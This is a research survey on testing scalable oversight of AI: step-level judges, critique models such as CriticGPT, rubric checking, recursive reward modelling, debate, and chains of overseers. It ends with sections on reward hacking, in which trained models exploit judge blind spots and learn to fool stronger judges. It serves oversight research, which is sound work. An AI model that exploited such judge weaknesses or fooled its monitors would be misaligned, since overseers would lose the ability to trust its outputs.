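| Judge | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions left alone, Omni-MATH | Average score, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
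| o1-mini (2024) | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |

All five judges did worse on the flawed solutions than on the correct ones, a pattern that *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also describes as general. Small specialised judges have improved greatly but still trail a general model from 2024 by 12 points. The comparison includes no leading model from 2026, but since o1-mini already scored 87.9, such a model would probably come close to the limit set by label errors. A designer who needs a weak judge should check this first.

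### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by planting errors in correct solutions instead of collecting existing errors. They took the solutions from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each step, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce contradictions between steps, missing conditions, subtly altered statements and other faults. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and approved more than 92% of the changes. The judge must label every step, and its score is a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one for right steps and one for wrong steps.

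People scored 83.8 on the benchmark, and the best model in early 2025 scored 68.8. GPRM-14B reached 74.6 in November 2026. Part of the remaining gap comes from redundant or circular steps, which the benchmark also counts as faults, although a redundant step doesn't make a solution false. The categories that cover false or contradictory steps are more relevant to oversight, and on those GPRM-14B scored 77.6 and people scored 84.3.

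Many judges approve most steps. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of right steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones, a gap that its overall score of 60 doesn't show. The benchmark is also a weak test of whether a judge accepts every step of a correct solution, because only 165 of its cases contain no errors.

### Why better maths scores do not show better oversight

In an early comparison of process and outcome feedback, Uesato and colleagues saw a clear difference only because they checked the steps as well as the final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored its reward models by final answers alone. Many later studies did the same with "best-of-*N*", in which a model writes *N* solutions, the judge picks one, and the experimenters check its final answer.

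Solutions with the right final answer often contain a wrong step. Among such solutions, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. In the Omni-MATH set, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions had the right answer. Someone who checked only final answers, even with a perfect answer key, would have accepted all 259. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but best-of-*N* would not show whether they do.

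Song and colleagues directly tested whether the two kinds of score agree. They used seven step-level reward models to choose among eight solutions per problem and compared the results with each model's PRMBench score. The rank correlation was −0.05. Math-Shepherd-7B, the worst of the seven at labelling steps, chose right answers 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best at labelling. The correlation is imprecise because there were only seven models, all scoring between 72.7% and 75.1% on best-of-eight. Still, models that differed by up to 18.5 points in labelling steps were almost equally good at choosing answers.

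Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, trained a judge to find the weakest step in a solution, then had the original model rewrite the solution from there. Final accuracy was at least as high as with rival judges in all 30 settings, with average gains of 1.4 to 1.7 points over the strongest rival. This is good evidence that the judge picks useful places to restart, but these may not be the first wrong step, and the gain doesn't measure how many flawed solutions the judge would accept.

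The same problem affects training. If a model solves more problems after training on process feedback, its capability has improved. To show that oversight improved, the experimenter has to measure how often the judge misses wrong steps, or how many wrong steps remain in the trained model's solutions that reach the right answer.

A judge's performance also depends on where its training labels come from. Math-Shepherd's developers estimated the quality of a step from how often continuing from it led to the right answer, which avoids the cost of human labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that such labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, and that a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. A judge they trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5 on their benchmark, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*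 (2026) likewise reports a very low score for a judge trained on automatically generated labels.

### Answering, telling good from bad, and stating the fault

A judge who names step 2 as the error may still be unable to explain what is wrong with it. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) used a benchmark that also asks for an explanation and a correction, but scored models only on finding the error. The explanation matters most to a person who has to decide whether to believe the judge.

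In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) separately measured a model's ability to produce an answer, to tell whether an answer is flawed, and to write a critique that lets a person see the flaw. In one of their examples, a model describes the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom. The useful critique is that the story actually takes place in a video game.

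They trained the same model on all three tasks, so that the critic would have access to whatever the answering model knew. They then put the abilities on one scale by having the model write two answers to each question:

- *Answering* is the average quality of a single answer.
- *Discrimination* is the quality of the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed.
- *Critique* is the quality of the answer chosen after the model criticises both and a person judges how valid and serious each criticism is.

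Suppose, with invented numbers, that both answers are right on 40 of 100 questions, both are wrong on 20, and exactly one is right on the other 40. Picking at random gets 40 + 20 = 60 right. If the model's own rating finds the right answer in 32 of the 40 mixed pairs, and its critiques lead a person to the right one in 26, the results are:

| Method | Right answers | Gain over answering |
|---|---|---|
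| Answering | 60 | |
| Critique | 66 | 6 |
| Discrimination | 72 | 12 |

The six-point gap between discrimination and critique comes from questions on which the model's rating favours the right answer but its critiques don't convince a person. The same model did both tasks, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the gap. The gap is therefore a useful control for capability, since a more knowledgeable model might raise all three numbers and leave it unchanged.

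Saunders and colleagues found such a gap between discrimination and critique for summaries, and it stayed about the same as models got larger. Among artificial tasks, discrimination beat critique on logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. The set-up slightly favours critiques, because the model can suggest a fault it is unsure about and let a person reject it.

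The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A model might rate a summary poorly because its style resembles careless writing, without having noticed any particular mistake. The models date from 2022 and were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current models. The method still works on current models, and is easiest to use on tasks with an answer key.

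#### Whether critiques helped people

The same researchers tested whether critiques help people find faults. Participants wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, and half the time they also saw eight suggestions from the model. With help, they found about 50% more. But people may accept a plausible criticism of a good summary, so the increase could come from mistaken criticisms.

To rule this out, some writers made their summaries deliberately misleading and recorded the flaw they had hidden. Participants found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. Each rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the improvement is probably real, though participants with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones to be valid, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the others.

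### Critics for code

McAleese and colleagues applied a similar test to programs written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained with RLHF. To obtain known faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

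Other programmers then rated critiques without knowing who had written them. They recorded separately whether a critique mentioned the known bug, whether it covered all serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints ("nitpicks"). Separate ratings are necessary because a critique that claims many bugs is more likely to include the real one.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. The researchers had selected bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which should have put the models at a disadvantage, so the models' lead is convincing, at least over this group of reviewers. They also used bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and a person had already noticed, which are more natural but easier for people to find. On these bugs, raters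 preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Models reported many more nonexistent bugs than people did and made trivial complaints more often. CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT, but still at a high rate. People who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. They often deleted the model's suggestions and less often added their own.

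A critic can often catch more bugs if it is also allowed to report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues generated many possible critiques with CriticGPT and used a reward model to choose among them, with an adjustable bonus for longer ones. When they raised the bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real problems but also reported more false ones. Experimenters comparing two critics therefore need to hold one of these rates fixed or report the whole curve relating them. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the model alone did at any setting. Nobody had established which balance would be best for training.

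Larger models also missed fewer bugs, so general capability explains some of the success. The researchers estimated that a model without critic training would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it supports the claim that critic training helped.

The test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so they don't show how often a critic would leave a correct program alone. A further experiment came closer by running CriticGPT on answers, most of them not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, second reviewers who saw its critique gave a much lower rating to 24% of the answers. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. But the first group included only answers the critic had flagged, and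 its arguments may have swayed some reviewers. In a cleaner comparison, reviewers would rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

### Can a judge check what it cannot solve?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recounts how earlier studies disagreed about how closely a model's ability to judge answers is related to its ability to solve the problems. Tan and colleagues, who created the benchmark JudgeBench, found a strong correlation, while Zeng and colleagues argued that the two abilities need not go together. Both studies compared average scores on whole datasets. A generally stronger model is likely to do well at both judging and solving, so these averages don't show whether being able to solve a particular problem helps a model judge answers to it.

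Lin and colleagues tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and recorded which questions each judge could answer. At first, being able to answer a question seemed to make a large difference to how well a judge evaluated other answers to it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% for judging answers to questions it had solved, and 32.7% for the rest.

Most of such a difference can arise even if the judge has no skill at judging. Questions that the judge gets wrong tend to be hard, so more of the answers to them are wrong. A judge that accepts 90% of answers regardless of quality would have an F1 score of 85% if 80% of the answers were right, but 33% if only 20% were.

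Lin and colleagues noticed this problem and found that judges did tend to accept answers too often. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on wrong answers, even for questions they had solved themselves.

#### Item by item

To remove the effect of the answer's quality, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each question, let *G* record whether the judge solved it, *J* whether its verdict was right, and *A* whether the answer under review was right. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of these, then

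partial correlation = (*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) × *r*(*J*,*A*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²)].

If *r*(*G*,*J*) is 0.4 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, half the original value. In the experiment, 25 of 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. The researchers conclude that judging is largely independent of solving.

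That conclusion is too strong, because correlations between yes/no variables can be small even when the effect is large. Suppose a judge solves 80% of questions, and its verdicts are right on 90% of those it solved and 70% of the others. The correlation is only 0.23, even though its error rate triples, from 10% to 30%, on the questions it didn't solve.

The experiment also reverses the situation that matters for oversight. Mostly weaker models wrote the answers and stronger ones judged them.

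#### Scoring the two groups separately

A designer can replace the correlation with a table of four rates. These numbers are invented:

| | Problems the judge can solve | Problems it cannot solve |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80% | 20% |

If 70 of the overseen model's 100 wrong answers are on problems the judge can solve, the overall catch rate is 62%. If only 30 of a better model's 100 wrong answers are on such problems, the rate falls to 38%, although the judge hasn't changed. The right-hand column is the better guide to oversight of stronger models, and the rates there can be much lower than the overall catch rate.

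To sort the problems, the judge should try each one several times before seeing any answer, because a single success may be luck. The right-hand column may contain few problems, so the experimenter should check that it includes enough wrong answers. A protocol that raises the catch rate only in the left-hand column may be helping the judge remember or apply what it already knows. The experimenter should divide the problems the same way in step-level tests and tests of critics.

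Lin and colleagues also showed judges their own earlier answers as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by 0.35 on average, and on MMLU-Pro it improved judging for models that could solve more than half of the questions. It is a poor remedy when the judge is weaker than the model it oversees, because a judge that relies on its own wrong answer will tend to reject a right one.

A model that can solve a problem may still fail to recognise a correct solution. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled attempts from all systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. At least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of tasks. Their own system, which uses a model to choose among attempts, reached 86.5%. It may have had fewer attempts to choose from, which could explain part of the gap. But in a direct test, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred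 the successful attempt to a failed one only 77.5% of the time, even with a fine-grained scale.

### Checking work against rubrics

Evaluators often assess long reports and agents' work with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a judge checks one by one, instead of a single overall verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this checking. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with a model's output, one requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs include research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and records of coding agents' work, which average about 49,400.

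In one simplified example, a coding agent is required not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. When a user asks for a secret key, the agent rightly refuses, but reveals a hidden instruction in its refusal. The judge still passes the agent because it protected the key.

Two groups of annotators labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, then resolved their disagreements. The judge is scored on balanced accuracy, which here is the average of its accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones.

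| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

The best models were about as accurate as people. The small Qwen model was nearly as accurate on reports but much less accurate on agents' records, where the evidence may be scattered across many actions. Average scores also don't show where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 87.8 on planning requirements but 72.1 on tool-use requirements.

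A judge that scores near 90 can still raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose it classifies 89.4% of both met and unmet requirements correctly, and an agent violates 5 of 100 requirements. The judge will flag about 4.5 real violations and about 10 requirements that the agent met, so more than two thirds of its flags will be wrong.

These results also depend on someone having written a good rubric. Peng and colleagues used requirements that people had written or checked, and removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The judge therefore had a list of what to check. A critic that reads a program without such a list has to find the fault first, and a high score on RuVerBench doesn't show that it would.

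## Testing recursive reward modelling and chains of overseers

A written critique helps a person judge one output. In recursive reward modelling, people use such help to train a stronger model, which then helps them train the next one. A test of a single critique covers only one step of this process. No experiment published up to late 2026 appears to have run the whole process and then checked whether the final model still did what people wanted.

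### The loop

Leike and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. People rate a model's outputs on a task they can evaluate unaided. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first assistant, A₁, to earn high predicted ratings.
2. A₁ helps people evaluate a second model, A₂, on a broader task. It might summarise long material, supply background information or solve a smaller problem that the person sets. A new reward model learns from these assisted ratings, and A₂ trains against it.
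3. A₂ helps people evaluate A₃, and so on.

Suppose A₂ writes research papers. People could first train A₁ to review whether the experiments are sound and the results new. They would do this by rating A₁'s reviews, which should be easier than judging whole papers without help. They would then use A₁'s reviews to rate A₂'s papers.

The loop assumes that evaluating work with help is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. An assistant extends the idea to harder questions. A₂ proposes a plan, A₁ looks for an objection, and the person only has to decide whether the objection defeats the plan. This works if A₁ finds a good objection whenever one exists, but a trained model may fail to do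 so.

The help also has to cover everything that matters. If A₁ checks only soundness and novelty, training may push A₂ towards writing sound, novel papers on trivial questions. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

### One link and the whole chain

An experimenter can test a single link by measuring how much the assistant helps. A test of the whole chain has to establish whether people would endorse the last model's work if they could evaluate it fully. As the chain grows, people do a smaller share of the evaluation themselves, so they have less chance of noticing that it has gone wrong.

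Good links don't guarantee a good chain. Suppose there are five levels, and each one judges correctly in 95% of cases when the level below has done so. The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Errors at the five levels | Cases still right at the end |
|---|---|
| Never fall on the same case | 75% |
| Independent | 77% (0.95⁵) |
| Always fall on the same cases | 95% |
| Each level also corrects half of the errors it inherits | 91% |

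The last row comes from applying one formula five times, starting from *p*₀ = 1:

*p*ₖ = 0.95 × *p*ₖ₋₁ + 0.5 × (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁).

With this much correction, even a very long chain stays at about 91%, whereas independent errors would eventually make an uncorrected chain unreliable. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate or shrink in practice, and suggest training models to look for earlier mistakes.

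Shared errors look harmless in the table, but a level that repeats the mistakes of the one below can't correct them.

### Summarising books by parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the full loop. A program split each book into about 200 passages. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. At each level, people compared alternative summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. Wu and colleagues say this counts as recursive reward modelling if we see the lower summaries as help for the people evaluating the higher ones.

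This saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, over 50 times as long as doing one of the smaller tasks.

To test the whole chain, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also received significantly lower ratings than any of the separate tasks used to produce them.

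For the smaller tasks, people judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which helps to explain this gap. An accurate summary of mistaken summaries could earn a high rating. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model had received too little of the chapter to make this clear, and it summarised the request as a marriage proposal. Someone rating the next level would have seen that mistaken summary but not the original passage.

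Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge each summary against the book, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and consulting the original text when necessary. This was impractical because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read whole books, so a new experiment could use this design.

Raters agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, so poor summaries made the training signal for the next level noisier. More training on the lowest level generally improved ratings one level up. Both findings suggest that errors at different levels are not independent. The study didn't measure uplift, however, because it didn't compare raters with and without the lower-level summaries.

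### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. One person reads two answers to a question, explains which parts are right and gives a verdict. Another person reads both answers and two such critiques before giving a verdict. At the third level, the person also reads two critiques of those critiques. Each verdict is an answer to the original question, so the researchers could measure accuracy at every level.

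Thirty-two graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice questions per task. A third-level verdict draws on six earlier pieces of work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with votes that required about the same total effort, such as a vote among seven plain answers. These are the results for the two tasks with three levels:

| Level | Maths, one judgment | Maths, vote with equal effort | English, one judgment | English, vote with equal effort |
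|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third level | 93.8% | | 67.2% | |

Accuracy in maths rose by 27 points from the plain answers to the third level, but voting among plain answers would have achieved most of that gain. The third level beat the best vote by 2.6 points in maths and 3.9 in English, or two to three questions out of 64. In all five tasks tested with two levels, critiques of critiques did at least as well as voting. Some benefit is therefore plausible, but the experiment is too small to show how much a third level adds.

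The same people then judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. The models wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and a person gave only the final verdict.

| Task and model | Person alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
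| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with the models' work than alone, though much of this gain could come from adopting the models' answers. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they were also more accurate, by up to 8.6 points, than the model had been at the level below. The third level lowered accuracy by one to three questions in three of the four rows and raised it by five questions in the other. These results don't clearly show that a longer chain helps.

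The choice of questions also made the task easier for a chain. Wen and colleagues removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong contain the errors it repeats in every attempt, which are the hardest for later levels to correct.

Chains made only of models gained little from extra levels. Wen and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly less than 70% of the time. When both outputs it was judging were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1% to 2% of the time at every level. When only one was right, it succeeded 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Stronger models may correct more errors, but a designer should measure these two rates before adding levels.

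### Partial tests from 2026

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains agents that divide a task, delegate the parts and receive rewards based on rubrics that they also learn to write. The agents succeeded on 74.3% and 65.1% of tasks in two text-based benchmarks, 5.4 and 13.1 percentage points more than agents trained with RAO, another recursive method. These scores measure capability. To test oversight, the experimenters would also have to count how often the rubrics rewarded parts that agents had done badly.

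*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) studies a chain of evaluators. It trains a small Llama model on reviews of conference papers, has it write new reviews, and mixes these with the following year's official reviews to train the next reviewer. The share of machine-written reviews is 0%, 33%, 66% or 100%, and an extension adds one more step to the chain. All versions of the next reviewer start from the same model and use the same training settings, so initial general capability can't explain differences between them. But each reviewer only learns to imitate reviews, and nobody uses the reviewers to help evaluate a stronger model, which recursive reward modelling requires.

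A test of the full loop could use the same control. Experimenters would train the final model several times from the same starting point, with and without help from the lower assistants, and pay people to fully evaluate a sample of each version's work. They could also plant known errors in the first assistant's feedback and count how many survive at each level, to measure directly whether errors accumulate.

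### Calculating the best length for a chain

Engels and colleagues used their ratings from single oversight games to calculate how a longer chain would perform. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so for *n* steps

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Adding steps to a chain of overseers narrows the capability gap at each step, but every added step is another chance to fail. Which effect is larger depends on how much the game favours the overseer.

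In an invented example, the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one rating point in either role. An overseer has a 400-point advantage over an overseen model of equal general ability in one game and no advantage in the other.

| Steps | 400-point advantage: each step | Whole chain | No advantage: each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
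| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |

With two steps, each overseer faces a model 200 points above it, so it keeps 200 points of its advantage and has a 76% chance of success. Two steps are best in this game, but in the other game any extra step lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues also show that as the overseer's advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches the capability gap times ln(10)/400. For a 400-point gap this is about 2.3, so even a very strong overseer gains nothing from dividing the gap into many small steps.

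They then applied the calculation to their four games, using the best number of steps for each:

| Game | Chance of success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right in half of single debates. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens, and the rate for debate approaches 50%.

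These percentages are weak forecasts. The models played only single steps, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at one step could affect the next. The 400-point gap is also wider than any gap in their data. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses one game can be trusted as the overseer in the next, although nothing in the experiment made it more trustworthy. The calculation is more useful for showing when extra steps could help than for predicting how often a real chain would succeed.

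### Extrapolating beyond human ability

One could object that no test on today's models can show what happens when a model surpasses everyone. Experimenters need to know which answers are right, so they choose tasks that someone can check. A far more capable model might make errors that nobody could recognise, or mislead a judge in ways that no current model has tried. A protocol could work at every capability gap tested and still fail with such a model.

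Researchers disagree widely about how hard the problem is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a conference debate from August 2026 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that current human institutions probably couldn't align superhuman AI. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, indicated that he strongly disagreed. Paul Christiano, who worked on both that proposal and the book-summary study, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The experiments so far can't settle which of these expert judgments is right.

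Supporters of testing can reply that trends and theory are more informative together than separately. Experiments show whether oversight gets better or worse as the gap grows. Theory identifies the conditions under which the trend should continue, some of which experimenters can test now. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes this approach. Besides debate, it calls for good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough possible strategies, and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. Even then, it claims sufficient alignment only for low-stakes uses, in which no single mistake is catastrophic.

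An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion with so many steps that nobody can find the flaw. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false, but not why, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error by challenging a step at random. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues from 2025 on when recursive forms of debate remain reliable despite such arguments. Experiments are still needed because a theorem about the best strategy doesn't show that training will find it.

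Irving considers existing experiments "too underpowered" to detect this problem, so their failure to find obfuscated arguments is not evidence that debate can handle such arguments. Irving wants more studies with human participants and more datasets designed to expose the problem.

The reply justifies testing, but it makes failures more informative than successes. If a protocol fails with a small gap, or gets steadily worse as the gap grows, there is little reason to rely on it for superhuman models. Success with a small gap is reassuring only if the conditions that produced it also hold with larger gaps. Experimenters could test one such condition by planting a single flaw in a long proof, hiding its location from both debaters and the judge, and lengthening the proof until the catch rate falls. If stronger debaters can handle longer proofs, experimenters could check whether the length they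 can handle grows as fast as the length of the arguments the models can produce.

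## Testing whether oversight holds when a model is trained against it

A protocol that works with a fixed model can fail during training, when the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge approves, whether or not it is correct. To test for this, an experimenter has to train a model on the judge's verdicts and check the results against a hidden answer key.

### Why accuracy on a fixed set is not enough

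In this invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but it accepts every wrong answer of one particular kind.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 40% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers in the blind spot | 2% | 50% |
| Answers accepted (the reward) | 49.4% | 86.5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90.6% | 45.5% |
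| Catch rate | 91% | 16% |

The judge is the same in both columns. Before training, the blind spot lowered its accuracy by only two points, so a test on a fixed set would hardly have revealed the problem. But an answer in the blind spot always earns a reward, while a right answer earns one only 90% of the time, so training pushes the model towards the blind spot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical overview from 2026, makes the general point that good predictions on one set of outputs don't guarantee good predictions on the outputs a model moves to under optimisation.

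A more accurate judge can train a worse model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of several sizes to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing models. At every size, judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict led to better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The comparisons also relied on a larger model trained on Reddit votes to measure story quality, and that model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

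Relying on a larger model in this way is risky. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also used a stronger judge as their reference. Models trained by judges that did not reason earned close to the maximum reward while the stronger judge's ratings of them fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Models trained by reasoning judges seemed to do much better, with high ratings from both judges. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, they found it had learned to fool the stronger judge too. A second judge can therefore miss reward hacking that an answer key would expose.

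### What to plot during training

The experimenter should test the model at regular intervals on questions held out of training, and plot the reward, the model's true accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts. Rising reward with falling accuracy is the clearest sign of reward hacking. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33% across three early checkpoints while the reward rose. Over the full training run, 141 of 320 held-out answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right.

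Measuring judge quality during training requires two curves, one for the share of wrong answers the judge catches and one for the share of right answers it accepts. Both are needed because Matthews correlation also shifts as the model's accuracy changes, even if these two rates stay the same.

High reward on new questions doesn't show that oversight is holding, because a model that has learned to convince the judge can do so on questions it has never seen. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between reward on training questions and reward on new ones was much smaller with a model as judge than with an answer key. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. Training on only a fifth of the questions sped up the whole process, including the reward hacking.

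Flat accuracy is harder to interpret than falling accuracy, because the training may have been too short or too weak to improve the model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes a control for this. Wang trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge. One judge's acceptance rate for the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any combination. One accepted answer from the larger model was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

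Wang then repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so the training method could improve it, and its accuracy had stayed flat under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which was not significant. Its flat accuracy under some judges is therefore weak evidence that their rewards were at fault, but its steep drops in accuracy under others are still a bad sign.

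The way experimenters sample answers can also make a model appear to improve. Wang's models answered with some randomness during training, and the accuracy of these answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Checks on four combinations showed that the random answers had mostly become more like each model's most likely answer, whose accuracy had hardly improved. Experimenters should therefore use the same sampling method throughout, preferably the one users will get.

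### Debate training with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

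The experiment had three main versions:

- *Single-player:* The model writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is right. The judge votes eight times, and the reward is the share of votes in the solution's favour.
- *Debate:* A critic argues against the solution before the judge votes. The same model plays both roles. If the solution earns a reward of *r*, the critique earns 1 − *r*.
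- *Verified reward:* The answer key replaces the judge, which gives an approximate ceiling.

In the first two versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

| Version | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Single-player | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verified reward | 77.3% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

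The 45% is imprecise because the gap is less than five points wide. The uncertainty reported for the three accuracies implies a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 74%. That interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The verified-reward figure also comes from a single training run, while the single-player version had three runs and debate had four.

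Comparing peak accuracy also overstates how well the single-player version works. Its accuracy fell after the peak, while accuracy under debate stayed close to its highest level. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training, so accuracy late in the run is closer to what they would get.

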